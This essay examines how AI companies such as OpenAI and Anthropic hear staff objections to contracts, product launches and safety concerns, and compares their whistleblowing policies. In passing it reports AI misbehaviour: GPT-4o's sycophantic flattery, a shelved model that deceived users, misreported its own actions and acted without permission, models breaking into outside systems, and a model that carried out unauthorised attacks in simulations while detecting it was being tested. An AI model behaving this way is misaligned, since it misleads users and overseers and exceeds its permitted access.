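An all-hands lets staff press the chief executive with follow-up questions, but asking a hostile question in front of a thousand colleagues takes courage. Office hours are easier for shy or frightened employees, though nobody else hears the answer. Written answers take longer, but they give everyone the same information and create a record that makes mistakes easy to find.

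After the announcement, OpenAI made at least one disputed legal claim, that its contract fixed existing surveillance and weapons rules in place even if the government later changed them. Bullock thought the contract did tie the Pentagon to current surveillance law, but he said the department could change its weapons policies whenever it wanted. thezvi reported that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim. Executives answering questions on a Saturday night are likely to overstate what a contract does. It would have been safer to say that they didn't know yet and that their lawyers would answer by Wednesday, though this would have looked weak that weekend.

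OpenAI also failed to answer the objection of Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team who resigned over the agreement. She accepted that AI had an important role in national security and wrote of her "deep respect" for Altman and the team, but she objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits. Surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", she wrote. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), the company replied that the agreement created a workable path and made its red lines clear, and promised to continue discussions with employees. This did not address her complaint that the deliberation should have come first. Altman had already admitted that the deal was rushed, but he had not explained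 how the company would decide next time.

For the border contract, the chief executive could publish the main objections with a reply to each, including objections that led to no change. The reply to the engineer who thinks the company should never work for border agencies would explain in a sentence why the chief executive disagrees. The reply to the researcher who found invented names would include the new clause, the date of the next test and the name of the person running it.

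### Anthropic's long messages to staff

Amodei often explains decisions to Anthropic's staff in long written messages. Two of them have become public, and they show the habit's benefits for staff and its possible drawbacks.

On 20 July 2025, Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. WIRED was the first to publish the message. The American Bazaar reported that the countries were the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and that Anthropic had previously avoided money from authoritarian governments.

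Amodei's main argument was that the Middle East had, by his estimate, "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that capital (quoted in Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). Staff could test part of this by asking how much the company could raise elsewhere. The rest of the argument depends on whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Someone who doubts that would count the extra capital as a reason against the investment.

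The chief executive then conceded the main objection, that the investment would enrich "dictators", and called this "a real downside". Staff therefore did not have to prove the point and could argue about whether the money was worth it.

He replied that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. This is true, but few objectors need a principle that strict. He would also need to answer people who accept that bad people will sometimes profit from Anthropic but still object to choosing them as investors, or worry that a company dependent on their money will find it harder to refuse their requests.

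Amodei also wrote that he wished the company were not in this position. Saying so may show objectors that he did not think their concern was foolish, though it does not strengthen the argument.

The passages the press quoted contain reasons for a plan but no request for staff's views, so on this evidence the message was an explanation, not a consultation. The explanation was specific enough that an employee could point to the sentence they disagreed with.

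Amodei sent the second message, 1,600 words about the Pentagon, to more than 2,000 employees on Friday 27 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He argued that OpenAI's technical safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model cannot detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. He also told staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the analysis of bulk acquired data. Anthropic refused because that analysis was the use it feared most.

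Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff which clause the negotiation had failed over and why he thought OpenAI's alternative would not work. But he also wrote that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not offered "dictator-style praise" to Trump, and he called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch".

The Information published the memo on Wednesday 4 March. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the memo's critics included people who had sympathised with Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees had just signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. Amodei apologised the next day for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Anthropic said it had not leaked the memo.

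### The Palantir partnership

Anthropic's 2024 partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, brought Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. OpenAI employees complained to Gold that this work had received little scrutiny, and Barak wrote that Anthropic's earlier defence contract had attracted relatively little attention. These comments by a rival's employees concern the public reaction and do not show what Anthropic's staff thought. A lack of publicity is also poor evidence that staff agreed.

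During the Pentagon dispute, Palantir offered Anthropic a system that would supposedly block certain uses of its models. In his leaked memo, Amodei wrote that Palantir assumed Anthropic's problem was "unhappy employees" and that it needed something to placate them or hide what was happening from them. This is only his account of Palantir's thinking, and it concerns the 2026 negotiations, so it is not evidence that staff had opposed the partnership in 2024. If he was right, Palantir was offering a safeguard meant to quieten staff, which would be similar to consulting them only for show.

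### Candour and the risk of leaks

Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, wrote that Amodei's long messages "almost never leak" and could find only these two cases. That is remarkable given how many people receive them. If each of 2,000 recipients independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a message to a reporter, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%. With 5,300 recipients, roughly Anthropic's later size, it would be about 41%. Real employees do not act independently, and a controversial message is more likely to leak than a dull one, but a growing company cannot rely on its past record of few leaks.

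The damage from a leak is hard to measure. On the day The Information published the memo, it argued that Amodei's comments threatened his chances of a compromise with the Pentagon. Soon afterwards, Michael said there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. But before the memo leaked, the Pentagon had announced its plan to blacklist Anthropic and Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", so the talks might well have failed anyway.

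Companies can try to avoid leaks by explaining sensitive decisions only in meetings. This did not work for OpenAI, because reporters got detailed accounts of both all-hands meetings almost immediately. Companies can also give the full reasons to a small group, but everyone else then has to accept the decision without knowing all of them. A third option is to write every message as if it will become public. Lawyers may then remove everything informative, but Altman's message of 2 March, in which he admitted a mistake to his staff and posted the same words on X, shows that this can be avoided.

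Executives can test each sentence in a message to staff by asking whether it helps staff judge the decision. The chief executive negotiating with the border agency should tell staff if the agency has rejected a right to audit errors, because they need to know that to decide whether the contract is acceptable. They don't need the chief executive's opinion of the agency's negotiators, which is what a newspaper would quote.

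## Hearing objections before a product launch

Staff who object to a product can usually try it before launch, whereas those who object to a contract have to argue from its wording and from what they expect the customer to do. Frontier AI companies test their models before releasing them, which gives staff several chances to find and report faults. Whether a report changes anything depends on its evidence and on whether it reaches someone who can delay the launch.

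### Where an objection can enter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a ChatGPT update in spring 2025. Automated tests scored the model on maths, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff talked to it in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The model also had to pass safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI tested for deception and invented facts too, but mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

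OpenAI's most capable models also go through its Preparedness Framework. Staff test for dangerous capabilities and send the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a report, which must include any observations that affect how to interpret the results. An employee who distrusts a test can thus raise that doubt with the SAG without making a formal complaint. The SAG can ask for deeper testing, recommend stronger safeguards or recommend the launch. But the framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model whose only problem is bad personal advice would not normally come before the SAG.

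At OpenAI, the chief executive and the board can delay a launch, while testers, safety researchers and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. OpenAI has said that company leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee depends heavily on what those leaders tell it. A tester's concern may reach the committee only through the executives who overruled it, and a concern about a minor update may not reach it at all.

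OpenAI has since described reviews that begin earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Objections raised early are easier to act on because the company has not yet announced a launch date or promised the product to customers.

### The GPT-4o update

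OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. One of the changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

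The evidence before launch conflicted. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review had no test for sycophancy.

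OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It launched the update, which it later said was "the wrong call". By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

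The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same thing. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both the training and the test.

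Still, we know about the testers' doubts because they turned out to be right. OpenAI did not publish how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had doubted earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they had doubts about half of all updates, overruling them may have been a sensible practice, even though it failed badly in this case.

The company promised to formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was indirect measurements or "qualitative signals" and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes are substantial, but the promise leaves open how strong a tester's impression has to be to block a launch and who decides.

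### What recording the testers' dissent would have required

A decision-maker can do very little with a tester's statement that a model feels slightly off. A useful record of the objection would need the conversations that prompted it, the harm the tester expected, how confident they were, and what they wanted the company to do.

Suppose one of the testers had written that the new version praised a plan to quit a job in anger in eight out of ten attempts, compared with two out of ten for the old version. The tester was about 60% confident that this would harm users in a crisis, and asked for one day to try fifty similar conversations. The launch team could then repeat the test. If the difference disappeared in a larger sample, the launch would go ahead and the tester would know why. If the difference held, the company would have measured the sycophancy the day before launch instead of the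 week after.

The record also needs a response from whoever approves the launch. That person would sign it, give a reason for overruling the tester, and name a result that would reverse the decision, such as a certain number of complaints about flattery in the first 48 hours. OpenAI did monitor users' reactions that weekend and acted fairly quickly, but with a written objection it would have known on Friday what to look for.

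After twenty or thirty launches, the company could compare these records with what happened and learn how much weight its testers' doubts deserve. But it should let testers object without filling in the whole record. Some of the GPT-4o testers noticed a change in tone before anyone had connected it to sycophancy, and a form that required a named fault and a percentage might have kept them quiet. The company would do better to accept a vague objection and assign a colleague to help the tester find examples.

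### Adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations, as part of a wider relaxation of its restrictions. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan and had raised concerns about users' well-being and the safety of children, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). Altman defended the feature as treating adult users like adults.

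OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in February, and Landymore reported both sides' accounts in Futurism. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...".

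The public evidence does not show who is right. A dismissal soon after an objection looks suspicious, but an executive who objects to a product can also commit misconduct, and outsiders have not seen the complaint or the investigation. Colleagues who share her doubts about a product know little more, so some may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. This was about two months after Beiermeister's dismissal, so we can infer little from it about whether her arguments persuaded anyone.

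Her objection raised both factual questions and a question of values. The company could measure how often its age checks mistake a fifteen-year-old for an adult, and agree in advance on an error rate that would stop the launch. It could also study the effects on adults' well-being, though that would take longer and the results would be harder to interpret. But whether a general-purpose assistant should offer erotica to consenting adults is largely a question of values. The chief executive is entitled to disagree with an executive in charge of product policy on that question, but should hear the objection and give a reason for the decision.

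### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision two days later in a guest essay for the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, believing that its only purpose was to answer them. She worried that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

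OpenAI had announced its safeguards in January. It would label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and users could turn off personalisation. It would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

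These safeguards answer many objections to the first version of the product. Hitzig expected that version to follow them, but she worried about later versions. She argued that once OpenAI depended on advertising revenue, it would have strong reasons to weaken its own rules, as she believed Facebook had done. A test before launch could confirm that advertisements don't change the product's current answers, but it could not show whether OpenAI will still follow its rules years later.

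To address Hitzig's objection, OpenAI would have had to make its promises harder to break, since adding more safeguards that it could change by itself would not have been enough. She suggested independent oversight with real power over how the company uses personal data, or a trust that controls the data on users' behalf. She also proposed charging businesses that profit from AI and using the money to subsidise free access for everyone else. OpenAI could reasonably reply that each of these proposals has drawbacks, and that advertising lets people who cannot afford a subscription use a better product.

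### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

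Scrapping Astra 6.1 had significant downsides for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The model was also less inclined than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks.

These researchers were probably more effective than the GPT-4o testers partly because they could compare the model with its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI had also already agreed to take these kinds of faults seriously. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published earlier that month, had sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. In early 2025,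 a bad result on deception would mostly have gone into a progress report. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it did so here.

Circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to withhold the model. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and another had gained access to an Australian health database. In August the company had paused some of its training work until it met stricter safety requirements, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said the pause would last "as long as it takes" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Releasing a more deceptive model a few weeks later would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also planned to build future versions on the same base model, so it was giving up only a release, not the whole investment. The same test results might not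 have stopped the release in a quieter year, or if the company could not have reused the model.

No public account describes anyone at OpenAI arguing for the launch. The case is therefore good evidence that test results can stop a product there, but much weaker evidence of what happens when researchers and executives disagree about the results.

### Weighing a test result against a judgement

An objection backed by a test result is easier to act on than one based on judgement, because other people can repeat the test and the decision-maker doesn't need to trust the person who ran it. Objections based on judgement can cover faults nobody has thought to measure, but the decision-maker has to guess how reliable the judgement is.

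In a made-up example, a company releases 50 updates a year, and five have a serious fault that its standard tests miss. Its expert testers are uneasy about four of those five, but also about nine of the 45 sound updates. Only four of their 13 warnings are right, so an executive who ignores any particular warning will usually be correct. The company can ignore all the warnings, hold back every flagged update for two weeks, or spend two days checking each one. The example assumes that the two-day check finds three of the four faults and clears all nine sound updates.

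| Response to a warning | Faulty updates released | Total delay to sound updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 5 | None |
| Hold the update for two weeks | 1 | 126 days |
| Investigate for two days | 2 | 18 days |

With these numbers, a short investigation is much better than ignoring the testers and causes much less delay than always obeying them. Investigating would be a worse choice if the faults were catastrophic, because one extra faulty release could then do more harm than months of delay. It would also be a worse choice if two days were too short to find anything. Hitzig's warning, for example, was about incentives that might take years to have an effect.

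Test results can also mislead. The GPT-4o launch went wrong partly because OpenAI gave too much weight to favourable results. Unfavourable results can also mislead if the test penalises behaviour that users want. Jain acknowledged this difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the company had to find the right line between a model that stays within its task and one that gives up too easily (ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A test that counted every unrequested step as a violation would give a better score to a model that stops to ask permission before opening a file. Before shelving a product over such a test, someone should read a sample of the failures and check that they would matter to users.

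Comparing a new model with the previous one has a further weakness, because the previous one may not be safe either. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. The model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But a company that checks only whether a new model is worse than the last one can come to accept faults that would once have stopped a release.

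If companies listen only to objections backed by tests, whoever chooses the tests also decides which objections count. A researcher worried about emotional reliance in April 2025 could not cite a result from the launch review, because the review did not measure it. Such a researcher needs time, computing power and a manager's permission to build a test. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in testing. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four independent evaluators deep access to its systems, and one of them, Transluce, will look for what is missing from the company's own alignment tests (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Staff who suspected a problem but had no test to prove it could suggest where Transluce might start.

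## Recording and answering a formal concern

A researcher whose manager has dismissed a doubt about a model can raise it formally with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules for handling such reports. Both companies accept anonymous reports and forbid retaliation against people who raise concerns. But neither publishes a deadline for answering a concern about a model's safety, so the answer may come too late to affect the launch.

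According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its reporting policy in October 2024, a few months after a row over its restrictive confidentiality agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. Anthropic revised its policy in February and posted the new version on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). Neither company appears to have issued a newer version since, although in July Anthropic again changed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the reporting policy helps to enforce.

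### One concern, two weeks before a launch

Suppose a company has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher discovers that colleagues tested an early version of a model, and that the company then trained it for another ten days. The summary executives read before approving the launch attributes the results to the finished model. The researcher's manager thinks the extra training made little difference, but the researcher disagrees and files a formal report on a Monday, day 0. The launch is on day 14 and repeating the test takes three days, so someone has to order a new test by day 11.

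### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out one procedure for misconduct and another for AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, leaking and breaking the law. A breach of OpenAI's own policies on AI counts as misconduct only if it is intentional. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework and gaps in its launch process.

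The researcher's report counts as misconduct if a colleague knowingly mislabelled the results. If the colleague forgot about the extra training, it is a safety concern, unless the mistake also broke the law. The researcher probably doesn't know which happened, and OpenAI does not explain in the policy how it decides between the two categories.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, which here means by Wednesday, day 2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy, then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The researcher gets an update by day 30, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If OpenAI closes the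 case that day, it may ask the researcher about retaliation between day 60 and day 75, but it does this only for certain types of report, such as harassment and discrimination.

By then the model has been on sale for weeks. OpenAI could meet all of these deadlines without telling the researcher anything substantive before day 14.

OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns has no deadlines. The company prefers staff to raise them first in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. But staff can go to Compliance at any time, either directly or through the Integrity Line, a reporting service it introduced in April 2024 that lets them exchange messages with Compliance while staying anonymous (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts and may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's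 Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people are already involved. OpenAI stresses that this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

Compliance has to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. That question suits the mislabelled test, because the executives thought they were reading results for the finished model, and Compliance could compare two dates and discover the error in an afternoon. But if the summary had disclosed the extra training in a footnote and the executives had approved the launch anyway, the right people would have decided with enough information, and Compliance could have closed the review without anyone repeating the test.

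Limiting the review in this way is defensible. Compliance officers are rarely experts on biological weapons, and a company that let them overrule its scientists might make worse decisions. OpenAI also warns that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that not every employee will be satisfied. But the researcher could fairly expect a reason. Compliance promises "timely consideration" and will communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so it could tell the researcher little more than that the review is over.

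### Anthropic's procedure for breaches of the RSP

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Employees who are unsure whether something is a breach can make an informal inquiry, an option Anthropic added in February 2026. Staff can also make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline, which starts an investigation, unlike an inquiry.

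At Anthropic, the report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Jared Kaplan held that post in December 2025. Staff can send the report to another executive instead. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and document its findings, and its quarterly updates to the board include even unsubstantiated reports. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company notifies the board promptly and may also tell the public.

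This suits the researcher better than OpenAI's review in one respect. If the RSP required results for the finished model, Anthropic has promised to investigate even an accidental breach of that requirement and record a finding.

But "promptly" sets no specific deadline. The RSO could order a new test on day 1 or reply on day 40 and probably defend either as prompt. The quarterly updates are little help before a launch. If the board received one the week before the researcher's report, the next would come on about day 84.

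The RSO's duties can also conflict, because the same officer approves deployments, interprets the RSP and by default investigates reports that someone broke it. In the example, the RSO would have approved the launch after reading the mislabelled summary. The researcher is not accusing the RSO of anything, but a finding in the researcher's favour would mean that the RSO had relied on bad evidence. The researcher would be wise to send the report to the other executive.

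When a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), Anthropic commits to sending it to at least one board member. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) noted that under the December 2025 version of the policy, such reports went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister and sits on the board, so sending the report to her would also satisfy the newer rule. Staff would be more reassured if a director from outside management received it.

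Anthropic has other policies for other kinds of misconduct, but it has not published them. In late 2025 it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Its answers, in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), describe a whistleblowing policy that covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. The researcher in the border-agency case, who found the model inventing names, would therefore probably have somewhere to report it at Anthropic, but outsiders can't see how the company would handle the report.

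| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgement | Day 2 | No deadline | No deadline |
| Update | Day 30 | No deadline | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject-matter experts | The RSO or another executive |
| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with sufficient information? | Did someone break the RSP? |
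| When the board hears | If the allegation is serious enough for the Audit Committee | If Compliance escalates it to the SSC | Every quarter, or promptly if the company confirms a material safety risk |

### Where an objection to a partnership would go

None of these procedures works well for an engineer who thinks the company should never work for border agencies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed concerns about business or policy decisions to the team responsible for the subject, so an employee who objected to a defence contract would probably have ended up talking to the people who negotiated it.

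OpenAI dropped that clause in 2026. It now asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The engineer could still try the safety procedure, since harm to society is a broad category and the company lists "misuse potential" as an example. Compliance would probably find that the chief executive was the right person to decide and knew what was in the contract, and close the review.

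An objection to how the company made the decision has a better chance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, complained that the company had not deliberated enough over the agreement's limits. That is close to what Compliance is supposed to check, and the new policy was six weeks old when OpenAI announced the deal. But OpenAI negotiated the deal in about three days, and a review without a deadline could hardly have finished in that time.

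At Anthropic, an objection to a partnership counts as a report only if the contract might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By default, the objection would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviews major contracts and would already have approved the one in question. Taking investment from Gulf states does not in itself breach the RSP, so an employee who opposed the investment would have had to object informally or rely on whatever Anthropic's unpublished policies allow.

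OpenAI has a fast route for complaints about bureaucracy. NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?* describes an email address where staff can report "friction" to senior leaders. Altman or Brockman sometimes steps in. Former employees credited it with a parking scheme for people with long commutes and a better system for granting API credits. A former team leader who had received dozens of these complaints found them very disruptive, because each one reached an overstretched team as an emergency. A similar inbox for safety concerns would annoy people too, but it could bring the mislabelled test to someone able to move the launch date.

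### What outside assessors found

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared OpenAI's new policy with 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. In this preliminary assessment, OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any frontier AI company. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the improvements.

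AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and the executives. It found no appeal process and no direct route to the SSC for someone who disagrees with the result. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond existing legal protections, because US technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will. OpenAI does not disclose how it monitors the system or how many reports it receives. AIWI also noted that the policy omits several duties under California law, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, but accepted that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down.

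The lack of an appeal matters most when the report is about someone senior. If an executive had told the team to relabel the test, the researcher would be asking Compliance to review the people who run the company, and would have nobody else inside the company to turn to if Compliance declined.

AIWI counted the new deadlines among OpenAI's main improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, and gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time. Neither assessment mentioned that the deadlines apply only to misconduct. An employee who relied on either one could file a safety concern and mistakenly believe that OpenAI had promised an update within 30 days.

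Some of the index's other scores are doubtful too. OpenAI got 0 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages, although its policy describes this. It got 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to a separate process for them. The Future of Life Institute also used the companies' survey answers, which may explain the 10 but not the 0.

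AIWI has given only its first thoughts on Anthropic's policy, based on the December 2025 version. It welcomed that Anthropic had published the policy without a scandal or regulator forcing it to, and that it was the first frontier AI company to promise to monitor its reporting system. But it found the relationship between this policy and Anthropic's unpublished ones confusing. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has kept the RSP's main procedural promises. That review could reveal that the company had left a report unanswered, but because it focuses on procedure, it would not necessarily show whether an answer was right. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 for both deadlines and appeals, and all nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their systems work.

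### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published a full whistleblowing policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and none appears to have done so since.

Google publishes a code of conduct that lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. When the Future of Life Institute asked Google in 2025 whether its whistleblowing policy was public, the company pointed to that code and mentioned several internal policies. It also said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators or other outsiders if it misses these deadlines. These would be stronger commitments than OpenAI or Anthropic has published. Nobody outside Google can verify them, and in the 2026 index the company got 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback.

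Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to the people it covers but not to the public. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk would be among the recipients. In the 2025 survey, xAI described an unpublished policy that covers only breaches of law and has no deadlines.

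Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish, and neither answered. One AI company, which AIWI has declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

An unpublished policy may still be a good one. Google averaged 5.6 out of 10 in the 2026 index, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4, while Meta averaged 4.7 and xAI 1.0. But the scores for unpublished policies depend heavily on what the companies chose to report. When a policy is published, lawyers and journalists can look for faults in the wording, such as a deadline that covers fewer reports than it seems to. Employees can also read the rules without anyone noticing. One insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* knew little about their employer's procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

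### Whether staff will use these procedures

Many of the current and former insiders whom AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues. AIWI later reported finding sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns anonymously to journalists. We cannot tell from the count alone how many of them had tried an internal channel first.

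AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern inside the company, partly because 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This figure is less alarming than it looks. About three quarters of the people who won awards from the Commission had also reported internally first, so we would expect such people to make up most retaliation cases too. A company can also hardly retaliate against someone if it doesn't know they reported anything. The advice is still sensible for someone with a lot of unvested equity, but if all staff follow it, the company will hear about mislabelled tests later.

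### Making the answer arrive in time

A company could require whoever handles a concern about a launch or a contract to answer it before the launch or the signature, instead of within a fixed number of days. The researcher would write "launch on day 14" at the top of the report. Compliance would compare the two dates on day 1 and tell the executives on day 2, and the team could have new results by day 6.

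Anyone could then delay a launch by filing a report on day 13. To prevent this, the company could let the chief executive proceed without waiting for the answer, if the chief executive signs a written reason and sends it to the board and the person who filed the report. Some public bodies, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, already guarantee dissenters a written reply.

Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. At OpenAI, that could be a member of the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic, a non-executive director. Either company could limit appeals to cases where the employee can point to evidence that the first review ignored, so that the board doesn't have to rehear every disagreement about a product.

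Publishing statistics is harder for a small company. If it receives four safety reports in a year and publishes the subject of each, colleagues may be able to guess who filed them. It could instead combine two or three years of reports and publish how many there were, the share that led to a change, and the median number of days to an answer. It could also publish how many answers came before the decision they concerned, which a researcher would most want to know before filing.

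## Dissent procedures in nuclear regulation, diplomacy and spaceflight

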